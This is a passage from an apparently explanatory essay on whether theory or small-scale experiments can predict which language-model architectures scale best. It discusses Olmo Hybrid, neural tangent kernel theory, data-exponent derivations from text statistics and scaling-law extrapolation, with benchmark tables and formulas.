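| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
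| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The theorem is about evaluating code, so a forecast based on it would probably have put the largest gains in code. Yet the hybrid was behind on code after pretraining and only slightly ahead after mid-training. These scores don't refute the theorem, because the benchmarks mostly test writing short programs rather than tracing long ones, but they do show that the theorem was a poor guide to which scores would improve.

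The largest gain was on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But Merrill and colleagues had also changed how the hybrid represents word positions. When the hybrid used Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9, a gain of 6 points instead of 14. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher.

The hybrid compared less well with the transformer after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For this stage, Merrill and colleagues reused much of the recipe from Olmo 3, the transformer. The hybrid still led on knowledge, but it scored 10.2 to Olmo 3's 20.4 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition that requires long reasoning. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training data suited the transformer better and that small rounding errors build up in the hybrid's recurrent memory.

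The two models differed in more than architecture. Olmo Hybrid used a better data mix and a different learning-rate schedule, and it has 7.0 billion parameters to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion. Early runs with the old data mix showed similar trends, so the architecture probably explains much of the 49%, but exactly how much is unknown.

### What the scaling fits establish

Merrill and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner comparison on smaller models. They trained seven sizes of each architecture, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data, and measured the loss at five points during each run. They then fitted a scaling law that separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

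L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here α and β are scaling exponents, unrelated to the α and β in the layer. When all five constants could vary, the estimates were too uncertain to separate the architectures. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the estimate of B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% ranges did not overlap. Because the exponent is low, this 12% difference means the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to bring the last term down to a given value.

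The same fit gives the transformer a slightly lower E, about 1.55 against 1.58 for the hybrid, and E matters more as models grow. With these rounded constants, the formula gives both architectures a loss of about 2.15 at 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, so the hybrid's advantage disappears. The measured losses were 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3. The fit with free exponents reproduces that gap, but its estimates are very uncertain. It projects that a 70-billion-parameter hybrid would need 1.89 times fewer tokens than a transformer, with a 95% range from 0.71 to 5.81, where a value below 1 means the hybrid would need more.

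The free fits used models of up to about 1 billion parameters, yet they predicted loss to within 0.3% for both 7-billion-parameter models and within 1.7% for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. But an error of 1.7% is about 0.03 in loss, roughly the gap between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, so a method can predict a large model's loss closely and still be too imprecise to pick the better of two designs.

### Why expressivity might improve scaling

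Web pages seldom mention swaps, so it is not obvious why the ability to follow them should help a model predict web pages. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation that builds on the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), which treats language modelling as a very long list of separate tasks, each either learned or not. Every token depends on exactly one task. The k-th most common task accounts for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant, so a few tasks are common and most are rare. A model learns a task once it has seen T tokens that depend on it, starting with the most common tasks. Each task uses up some of the model's parameters.

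In D tokens, task k comes up about D·k^−(a+1) times, leaving out a constant. The rarest task the model can learn comes up T times, so its k is about (D/T)^(1/(a+1)). Rarer tasks together make up a share of the text proportional to k^−a. The excess loss is therefore proportional to (T/D)^(a/(a+1)), so the scaling law is a power law in D.

To bring in expressivity, Merrill and colleagues add three assumptions:

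- An architecture can express each task with probability 1 − ε, however common the task is. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε.
- Learning an expressible task lowers the loss on its tokens by Δ. Learning an inexpressible one lowers it by Δ′, which is no larger than Δ and may be zero.
- An expressible task takes C parameters and T relevant tokens to learn. An inexpressible one takes C′ parameters and T′ tokens, which are at least as large, because the model has to memorise many cases instead of learning a compact rule.

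The coefficient of the data term is then proportional to

(1 − ε)·Δ·T^γ + ε·Δ′·T′^γ, where γ = a/(a+1)

The exponent γ depends only on how common the tasks are, so a more expressive architecture lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. It can also do better on tasks that both architectures can express, because it uses fewer parameters on hard tasks and has more left for the rest.

The predicted effect on the average loss depends heavily on the assumption about frequency. It would be far smaller if the tasks that transformers cannot express were mostly rare ones, like following five cups. Nobody has measured ε either. Suppose the hybrid can express every task, Δ′ equals Δ and γ is 0.22. If an inexpressible task takes ten times as much data, a transformer would have to be unable to express about 20% of tasks to account for the measured difference in B. If it takes a thousand times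 as much, about 4% would be enough, and the theory is compatible with either case.

The theory also leaves open whether greater expressivity would lower E, A, B or some combination of them, because that depends on the constants. Merrill and colleagues chose the version in which only T′ differs after seeing that only B had clearly improved. They describe the theory as a plausible explanation and warn against relying on its exact numbers.

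### What theory chose and what experiments chose

Merrill made a general prediction before Olmo Hybrid existed, arguing in a 2025 dissertation that an architecture should be as expressive as possible while remaining trainable and scalable. Ai2 wrote in its announcement that the theoretical case for hybrids led it to scale them up. The result went in the direction the theory suggested, but other groups had been reporting encouraging results with hybrids since 2024, so a forecaster could have made the same prediction without the theory.

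Experiments settled the details. The team chose Gated DeltaNet and the 3:1 ratio after trial runs with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and later repeated the comparison more carefully. The theorem requires only one switch between layer types and does not imply any particular ratio. These are the results at 1 billion parameters, in bits per byte on a set of benchmark tasks, where lower is better:

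| Design | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.677 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2, 3:1 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, 1:1 | 0.674 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, 3:1 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, 7:1 | 0.675 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, 3:1, no negative eigenvalues | 0.667 |

The weak result for Mamba-2 partly agrees with the theory, since Mamba layers cannot compute anything outside TC⁰. But transformers have the same limit, so it cannot explain why the transformer beat the Mamba-2 hybrid.

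The bottom row is a bigger problem for the theory, because removing negative eigenvalues made almost no difference there, even though it ruined the small hybrid's ability to follow swaps. The differences at other sizes were mostly small and inconsistent. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this possible conflict. One possible explanation is that Gated DeltaNet is more expressive than a transformer even without negative eigenvalues, which is an open question. Another is that the benefit comes from something other than expressivity. For example, recurrent layers may make training more stable, since Olmo 3 had a growing number of sudden jumps in its gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) and Olmo Hybrid did not.

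### Other hybrids and later tests

Most developers of hybrids have not used the feature that the theory singles out. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use Gated DeltaNet or a close relative without negative eigenvalues. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the Granite and Nemotron models still use Mamba layers. Recurrent layers need much less computing power to process long texts, so developers have enough reason to adopt them regardless of their expressive power.

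The closest thing to an independent test is *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), which extends KDA, the recurrent layer from Kimi Linear, so that a single update can rotate the memory as well as reflect it. In theory the new layer can follow every rearrangement of four objects, and in small experiments it did so much better than the original, although its accuracy still declined on long inputs. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, average accuracy was 54.06% with the new layer and 54.09% with the old one. In hybrids the new layer was slightly more accurate but slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Siems and Grazzi had both helped to introduce negative eigenvalues, so they had little reason to play down a gain.

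Their results do support recurrent layers in general. Models with either version had a lower loss than a transformer baseline at every size compared. The trained language models also used the added range, mainly in their first two layers, though it is unclear what for. The new layer could in theory track a harder set of rearrangements of five objects, but it never learned to do so with standard training.

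Theory has had some success elsewhere. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) analyses models that mix ordinary attention with attention to nearby tokens only, and tests its predictions on artificial languages. The findings also held for a small collection of Wikipedia text, where the mixed models predicted words best.

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) examined where Olmo Hybrid's advantage comes from. They expected a large advantage where the model has to track a changing situation and a small one where it can copy from earlier text. The hybrid gave about 4% more probability than Olmo 3 to the correct token when it was part of a noun, verb or other content word, and about 2% more for function words such as "the". The advantage almost vanished on long repeated passages. This is a better test of the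 theory than average loss, because the theory predicted beforehand where the gains should be.

Even so, the formal limit on transformers cannot explain all of the pattern. In one of Li and Merrill's tests, a text introduces a man and a woman with different jobs, continues with unrelated sentences, and then requires "he" or "she" for the person with one of those jobs. The hybrid did better, even though the task only requires looking up who had the job, which attention can easily express. Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help a model keep track of people and things as a text introduces them. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) says only that the gain on content words is "perhaps" related to state tracking.

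*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) provides more direct evidence from inside trained hybrids. It reports that their recurrent layers help construct the query and their attention layers then perform the lookup. The hybrid in Merrill and colleagues' proof divides the work in much the same way.

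## Calculating how well a network will learn

Nobody calculated Olmo Hybrid's loss before Ai2 trained it. Theory gave a reason to expect an improvement, but only measurement showed how large it was. Calculating the loss would require working out how training changes seven billion weights, each of which affects how the others change. Theorists can do this for simplified networks. Since February 2026 they have also been able to derive the exponent for data in a language model's scaling law from statistics of the text.

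### The neural tangent kernel

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, but any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. If training moves every weight only slightly from its random starting value, a straight-line approximation stays accurate throughout:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In this formula, x is an input, such as an image, θ is the list of all the weights, and θ₀ is that list before training. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight alone increased slightly. Because the approximation never updates this gradient, training becomes linear regression (the many-dimensional version of fitting a line to points), which has an exact solution.

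That solution depends on how much a training step for one input changes the output for another. If the same weights matter for both, raising one output raises the other too. The neural tangent kernel measures this overlap:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Jacot and colleagues. Suppose a network that outputs roughly zero before training is trained on a single example x₁ with the correct output y₁. After training, its output for a new input x is y₁ · K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁). If x overlaps with x₁ half as much as x₁ overlaps with itself, the output is half of y₁. With many examples, a matrix equation replaces the division.

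The kernel depends on the network's design. In a network with one linear layer, f(x) = w · x, the gradient is x itself, so K(x, x′) = x · x′ and the network treats two inputs as similar if they point in similar directions. More layers, or neurons that apply a curved function, give a different kernel. The random starting weights also affect the kernel in a small network, but in a very wide one their effects average out, so all networks of the same design have nearly the same kernel. Width also keeps the straight-line approximation accurate, at least under the usual rule for setting the starting weights, because with so many weights, each needs to change only slightly to change the output. A theorist can then calculate what the network will do after training without having to train it.

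### From the kernel to the test error

Simon (2021), in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, described how to get from the kernel to the error on new inputs. Every kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns that the network picks up more or less easily, and any task is a weighted sum of them. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue λ, and the network learns it to the extent

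λ / (λ + C)

Simon calls this quantity learnability. It runs from 0 (not learned at all) to 1 (learned perfectly). The number C is the same for every eigenfunction and shrinks as the training set grows. Simon also proved that the learnabilities add up to exactly the number of training examples, which determines C. Suppose a kernel had only four eigenfunctions:

| Eigenvalue | 9 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
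| Learnability with 2 examples (C = 1) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Learnability with 3 examples (C ≈ 0.15) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

When trained on two examples, the network does well on a task made of the first two patterns and badly on one made of the last two. A different design would have different eigenvalues, so the theory can in principle show which of two designs suits a task before anyone trains either.

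In Simon's experiments, the predicted error closely matched the error of real networks on four functions of bit strings, across a range of training-set sizes. The theory assumes infinite width, but it usually works for layers a few hundred neurons wide. However, it covered only squared error, not the loss that language models use, and theorists knew the eigenvalues only in the simplest cases.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximate formula for the eigenvalues on real images. It treats each eigenfunction as a polynomial in the directions along which the images vary most. The eigenvalue is the product of the variances along the directions involved, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. For example, if two directions have variances of 0.5 and 0.1,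 a pattern that multiplies them together has an eigenvalue of 0.05 times the degree-two coefficient. Patterns that combine several low-variance directions therefore take far more examples to learn.

Karkada and colleagues used this formula to predict how the error of kernel regression on three image collections, including ImageNet, would fall with more data. They needed only the images' variances and covariances and a polynomial description of the labels. When the target was itself a polynomial, they also predicted the constant factors correctly, which most theories of learning leave out. The formula covers the kernels of wide fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, but it does not cover attention.

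### What a fixed kernel misses

A network whose weights hardly change during training keeps the internal features that its random initial weights gave it, but real networks develop new ones. For example, an image classifier may develop neurons that respond to ears or wheels, and later layers build on these features.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured what this costs. They trained an image network to tell dogs from horses, and trained its kernels on the same pictures. In each case the error fell as a power of the number of pictures:

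| Learner | Exponent | Pictures needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the actual network at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as many |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times as many |
| The network itself | 0.307 | 10 times as many |

The gap therefore grows with the amount of data. It persisted when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, the learning rate and the training method. The kernel also kept changing through most of training, so recomputing it once after a short warm-up would not fix the theory. Beyond a certain width, the network got worse and its error moved towards that of the infinitely wide kernel, so the limit that makes the calculation possible also loses some of the network's performance.

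Infinitely wide networks can learn features if engineers scale down the last layer more strongly, which forces the weights to move further, but the equations are then much harder to solve. Simon and colleagues list many solved examples that each capture part of the behaviour, and acknowledge that no unified framework has emerged.

The kernel theory is still useful. Karkada and colleagues found that networks that do learn features acquired the polynomials in the order the theory predicts. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it a little further for a particular purpose) changes the weights so little that the linear approximation nearly holds. But for a new architecture trained from scratch, even the exponent the theory predicts may be wrong.

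### Scores from untrained networks

A less ambitious approach is to compute a single number from an untrained network and check whether it goes along with good performance after training. Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, proposed one that measures how far a network is from a straight line. For a function of one variable it is

NLC = √( E[f′(x)²] · Var(x) / Var(f(x)) )

where E is the average over inputs, f′ is the slope and Var is the variance. For a straight line the slope is constant and the coefficient is exactly 1. If x follows a standard bell curve, sin(x) scores about 1.15, while sin(10x), which wiggles ten times as fast, scores about 10. For a full network, a table of slopes takes the place of f′.

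A high coefficient is bad because it means the network is too sensitive to small differences in its input. At a coefficient of 1,000, changing an image by a random 0.1% scrambles the output, and a new picture of a dog differs from the training pictures by much more than that. Philipp tested this on a wide range of randomly generated fully connected networks and on convolutional ones. Only networks whose coefficient started between 1 and 5 reached the best test error, and those that started above 100,000 did no better than chance.

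However, a network that scored between 1 and 5 could still do no better than chance, and no single score was best for every type of design. The coefficient can therefore rule out hopeless designs but can't pick the best of the reasonable ones. Presumably, it would not rule out any serious new language architecture. Philipp's experiments were also small and did not include transformers.

Researchers in architecture search, where a program looks for the best of thousands of designs, have invented many such training-free scores. One well-known kind passes a few images through an untrained network, records which neurons each image activates, and scores the design higher when different images produce different patterns. Ranking designs by their number of parameters often works about as well as using the more elaborate scores. Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so a score can look predictive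 just because it rises with size.

Philipp found that the nonlinearity coefficient barely changes when the layers get wider, even though widening them adds parameters, so it is not just another way of counting parameters. A parameter count cannot rank candidates of the same size, such as Merrill and colleagues' trial designs, which all had about 1 billion parameters.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

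In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) asked how much text any good learner needs before it can use words further back, rather than solving the training of a particular network.

Let H_n be the lowest loss that any model could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. Seeing more tokens helps, but by less and less. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the remaining gap shrinks as a power of n:

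H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

They then look at pairs of tokens. In a collection of cup puzzles, "cup" would follow "ball" five places later more often than chance would put it there. Making this comparison for every pair of tokens at distance n gives a large table, and the strength of its strongest pattern also falls as a power of the distance:

correlation at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

A model that trains on P tokens has to estimate these correlations from a finite sample. As with coin tosses, halving the sampling error takes four times as many observations, so the noise is proportional to P^(−1/2). A correlation is detectable only if it is stronger than the noise. The furthest useful distance, n*, is where the two are equal:

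(n*)^(−β) ∝ P^(−1/2), so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within this horizon and can use nothing beyond it. Its loss is then close to H_n at n = n*, and substituting the horizon into the formula for H_n gives

L(P) − H_∞ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

So the scaling exponent for data is γ/(2β). TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, has γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185. Ten times as much text extends the horizon by a factor of about 3.7 and removes about 35% of the excess loss. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives an exponent of about 0.141.

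Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on different amounts of each text. The models had up to 600 million parameters, enough that only the supply of text limited them. The table gives the predictions with their error ranges and the 95% ranges of the measured exponents:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured on the first 5 points of the curve | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
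| Measured on the first 12 points (TinyStories) or all 8 (WikiText) | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

This is a good match for a formula that nobody adjusted to fit the learning curves. The match is closest at the start of the TinyStories curve and only barely acceptable once the fit includes 12 points. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail as the horizon approaches the longest text a model can process at once, which may explain why the match worsens.

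Cagnetta and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. The theory implies that the loss at every distance n follows the same curve once one axis is rescaled by n^γ and the other by n^(2β). The curves for the GPT-2-style transformers did match, and the match got visibly worse when β was moved outside its error range. For a LLaMA-style transformer on TinyStories, the curves matched best at a β of about 0.65. With that value, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss still agreed with an exponent of 0.185. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy.

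### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for the architecture. Design enters only through the assumption that the model learns quickly within its horizon. If the errors there shrink as P^(−δ), the full result is

L(P) − H_∞ ∝ P^(−min(δ, γ/(2β)))

The text determines a design's exponent if δ is above γ/(2β), and otherwise the exponent is δ. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to learn too slowly to reach that threshold. They checked after training that their transformers were fast enough, but the theory gives no way to calculate δ for a design that nobody has trained.

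The other input, γ, also comes from trained models. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, there are about 550 billion possible three-token sequences, far too many to count how often each one leads to each next token. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore trained models on as much text as they had and measured how the loss fell with n. For WikiText, the estimate of γ uses only three points. On TinyStories, the curves were similar for two kinds of transformer, for the recurrent model Mamba, and for a method that only counts token sequences. This suggests that γ depends on the text rather than the architecture, so someone could measure it with an old architecture and use it for a new one.

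The largest training sets in these experiments gave a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. In WikiText the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change once the horizon passes that distance.

Correlations between pairs also don't capture everything a model can learn from text. In parity, for example, no single bit is correlated with the answer, so the noise argument gives no amount of data at which a model should learn the task, yet recurrent networks can learn it. Cagnetta and colleagues mention another exception, an artificial language that convolutional networks learn from less data than the horizon argument allows, although the results for transformers are consistent with the argument.

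### Power laws without power-law data

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) gives a reason for caution about any theory that traces scaling laws to power laws in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks. Each walk is like a trip across a map with 8,000 towns and 50,000 roads between randomly chosen pairs, where the traveller leaves each town by a random road. The training text is the list of towns visited. Nothing in this data follows a power law, and the correlation between towns in the list decays exponentially. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75.

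The horizon cannot explain the improvement, because the current town already contains everything useful for predicting the next one. Instead, the model gets better at estimating where each road leads. Cagnetta and colleagues call this learning within the horizon, and δ determines its rate. The random walks therefore don't contradict the formula γ/(2β), but they show that a power law in the loss is weak evidence for the horizon explanation, and that the rescaled curves are better evidence.

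The same experiment is evidence against the idea that data alone determines the exponent. A program that counts how often the traveller takes each road would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of tokens, so its exponent is 1. The transformer learned the same walks more slowly. How engineers set up a transformer may also affect the exponent. In preliminary tests on real text, the exponent for model size rose from about 0.35 to 0.5 under a different rule for scaling the starting weights and learning rates.

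On ordinary web text, Barkeshli and colleagues measured data exponents of about 0.4 to 0.5, far above the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues reported. Different fitting methods probably explain part of the gap. Barkeshli and colleagues subtract the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and warn that leaving it in can reduce an exponent by more than half. Cagnetta and colleagues fit straight lines to the logarithm of the loss without subtracting anything. They do this for both γ and the learning curves, so the two may still agree after a correction, even if the exponents change.

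### Whether architectures share an exponent

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures, perhaps including state-space models such as Mamba, have the same data exponent on any given text and differ only by a constant factor. This is a conjecture, because they measured learning curves only for transformers. Two other papers give it some independent support. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, says fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the details of the architecture, which it calls an empirical puzzle. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) suggests that one relationship between performance and model size may hold for both transformers and a modern recurrent design, although the recurrent models reached a lower loss for the same compute.

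The clearest evidence against a universal exponent comes from the LSTM, an older recurrent design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The widening gap implies that the two designs have different exponents for compute. A modern transformer and one without the main improvements since 2017 had almost the same exponent. The models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, and an exponent for compute is not the same as an exponent for data. Still, the results suggest that small design changes barely affect the exponent, while a change to a different family of architectures, which forecasters care about most, may change it.

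Even if all serious designs shared an exponent, a forecaster would still need the constant. In Merrill and colleagues' scaling fits, a 12% difference in the constant nearly doubled the amount of text required. The formula γ/(2β) gives no information about the constant, so a forecaster cannot use it to choose between two designs that share the exponent.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, draw the same conclusion from a different theory. They argue that the exponents of present language models come from general mechanisms that hardly depend on the text:

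L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, adjusted for step size, m is the width of the layers, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent is 1/3 because the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives weaker training signals as the predictions become more confident. When a model reads each text only once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is also 1/3. Ten times the data would then remove 54% of the part of the excess loss that depends on data, compared with 35% at an exponent of 0.185.

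Liu and Gore propose that the text sets the exponent early in training and the general mechanism sets it later, so each theory is right at a different stage. Their best evidence is that the formula fits three existing families of transformers. When they let the time exponent vary for four models from one family, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They present the wider claim as a hypothesis.

They also predict that looped transformers, a newer design that passes the text through the same layers several times, should keep the three exponents and mainly change c_ℓ. If that is right, researchers can know the exponents for these designs before training them. But Liu and Gore obtain c_ℓ and the other constants by fitting trained models, and do not yet have a method for calculating them from a design.

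## Predicting large models from small ones

Liu and Gore could not calculate the constants in their formula, but engineers can measure constants like these on small models and extrapolate to a model that costs hundreds of times as much to train. This works only if the large model stays on the fitted curve and the measurements are precise enough to distinguish two designs.

### Fitting and testing a forecast

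*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) follows a common procedure. The experimenters trained models of 100 million, 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters across five compute budgets. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on less text, so the loss is high for very small models, which have too few weights, and for very large ones, which train on too little text. A parabola fitted to the results at each budget gives the best model size for that budget. A curve through the best points at all five budgets gives the scaling law.

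Some recent forecasts made this way were off by less than 1%. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered a forecast before training its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card of a smaller Delphi model, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports errors of at most 0.66% for transformers that analyse particle collisions, on five held-out models trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a maximum error of 0.96% for language models with up to 7 billion parameters, even when the mix of data was new. The method is several years old, and MIT CSAIL's *Predicting how well neural networks will scale* describes an early version that cut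 the computing power needed by a factor of fifty.

The choice of formula can make a large difference. Merrill and colleagues used the common additive law, in which model size N and data D contribute separate terms. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, add one more exponent, k, which lets the two interact:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the additive law again. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to their own training runs, then forecast three larger models with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters. They also tried fitting only the cheap runs, those with either a small model or little data. The average errors were:

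| Runs used for the fit | Additive law | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| Cheap runs only | 14.63% | 1.15% |

The additive law had been off by only 0.81% within the range of the original runs, so its good fit to small models had given little warning of its larger errors outside that range. On a second collection of runs, the two laws did about equally well when fitted to all the data (errors of 2.46% and 2.31%), but the additive law again did much worse when fitted to the low-compute runs alone.

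Because loss changes slowly with compute, a 1% error in predicted loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, of which 1.6 would remain with unlimited compute, and the scaling exponent is 0.1. A 1% error is then 0.025, or nearly 3% of the remaining 0.9, and reducing the loss by that much takes about a third more compute. A forecast with this error is good enough for planning a training run but could miss an architecture that needs a quarter less compute. An error of 0.2% corresponds to only about 6% more compute. When engineers compare two designs on the same data, some of the error probably cancels.

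Bad extrapolation has been expensive. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded from small models that parameters should grow much faster than training data as compute increases. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers who followed the earlier rule trained their large models on too little text. Later work attributed the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how researchers counted parameters and tuned the learning rate.

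### Measuring the gain from a new design

To compare designs, laboratories usually convert a difference in loss into a difference in compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how its engineers train the current design at a series of sizes, which they call a scaling ladder, and fit a law L = f(C) to the results. If a candidate design reaches a loss L′ with compute C′, they work out how much compute the current design would have needed:

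efficiency gain = f⁻¹(L′) / C′

A gain of 1.3 means the current design needs 30% more compute to do as well. Engineers measure the gain at several sizes because the apparent benefits of new ideas often shrink as compute grows. A change that passes becomes part of the next baseline.

Which of two designs is more efficient can depend on whether engineers count arithmetic operations or training time. Microsoft's model alternates ordinary layers with mixture-of-experts layers, which hold hundreds of small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The engineers tested a version with experts in every layer, including one expert that all tokens share. Its efficiency gain was 1.03 when they counted arithmetic operations and 0.82 when they counted training time, so they kept the alternating design. They could not have made this choice from a theory that predicted only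 the loss of both designs, even exactly, because training time also depends on Microsoft's chips and software.

### Why the ranking can reverse

Suppose two designs have these excess losses, with compute C in arbitrary units:

| Compute C | First design: 4·C^(−0.05) | Second design: 5·C^(−0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| 70,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

The first design has the smaller constant and the second has the larger exponent. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the first design's excess loss and 15% of the second's, so the second performs better above about C = 70,000. A laboratory that compared them only at C = 1,000 would choose the first design, which is the wrong choice for a large model.

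Measuring at two sizes can show that the gap between the designs is closing. The second design's excess loss is 14% higher than the first's at C = 100, but only 9% higher at C = 1,000. It is still hard to tell where the curves will cross. If the values at C = 1,000 are right but the second exponent is really 0.06, they cross at a C of about 4.9 million. If it is 0.08, they cross near 17,000. An error of 0.01 in either direction therefore leaves a nearly 300-fold range for the crossing point.

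*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast reaches. Forecasts are also uncertain because small models give very little information about E, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. At large enough scales, the design with the lower E always has the lower loss. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied wildly.

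This affected a comparison of where to put a transformer's normalization steps, which keep the numbers inside the model at a steady scale. The original transformer put them after each layer's main computation. The field took nearly three years to settle on putting them before, and did so because of a theoretical analysis of the signals at the start of training. Lourie and colleagues compared the two placements in models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and normalizing before was better throughout this range. When they let each design have its own E, the extrapolated curves crossed, and normalizing after became better at larger sizes. When they assumed the same E for both, normalizing before remained better. They favoured normalizing before because it was better where they had data and easier to tune. That is sensible, but they already knew which answer the field had reached.

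### Reversals between real architectures

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the best architecture changed with scale. One candidate was the Evolved Transformer, a design that came out of an automated search. Its loss compares with the standard transformer's as follows:

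| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 |

The Evolved Transformer's lead at the smallest size was slight, and it had 19 million parameters compared with the transformer's 16 million. At the largest size, it had fewer parameters than the transformer but used more computation. Other designs had clearer problems with scaling. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation, improved only from 2.23 to 2.16 between the base and large sizes, while the transformer improved from 1.75 to 1.61.

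Tay and colleagues trained all the architectures for the same number of steps with the same learning-rate schedule, so some designs may have done badly because the settings did not suit them. The Universal Transformer, an early looped design, was among those that scaled poorly. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) revisited looped designs and fitted a separate set of hyperparameters for each architecture. Repeating the layers a fixed number of times did not improve the scaling exponent, but increasing the number of repetitions as training progressed did.

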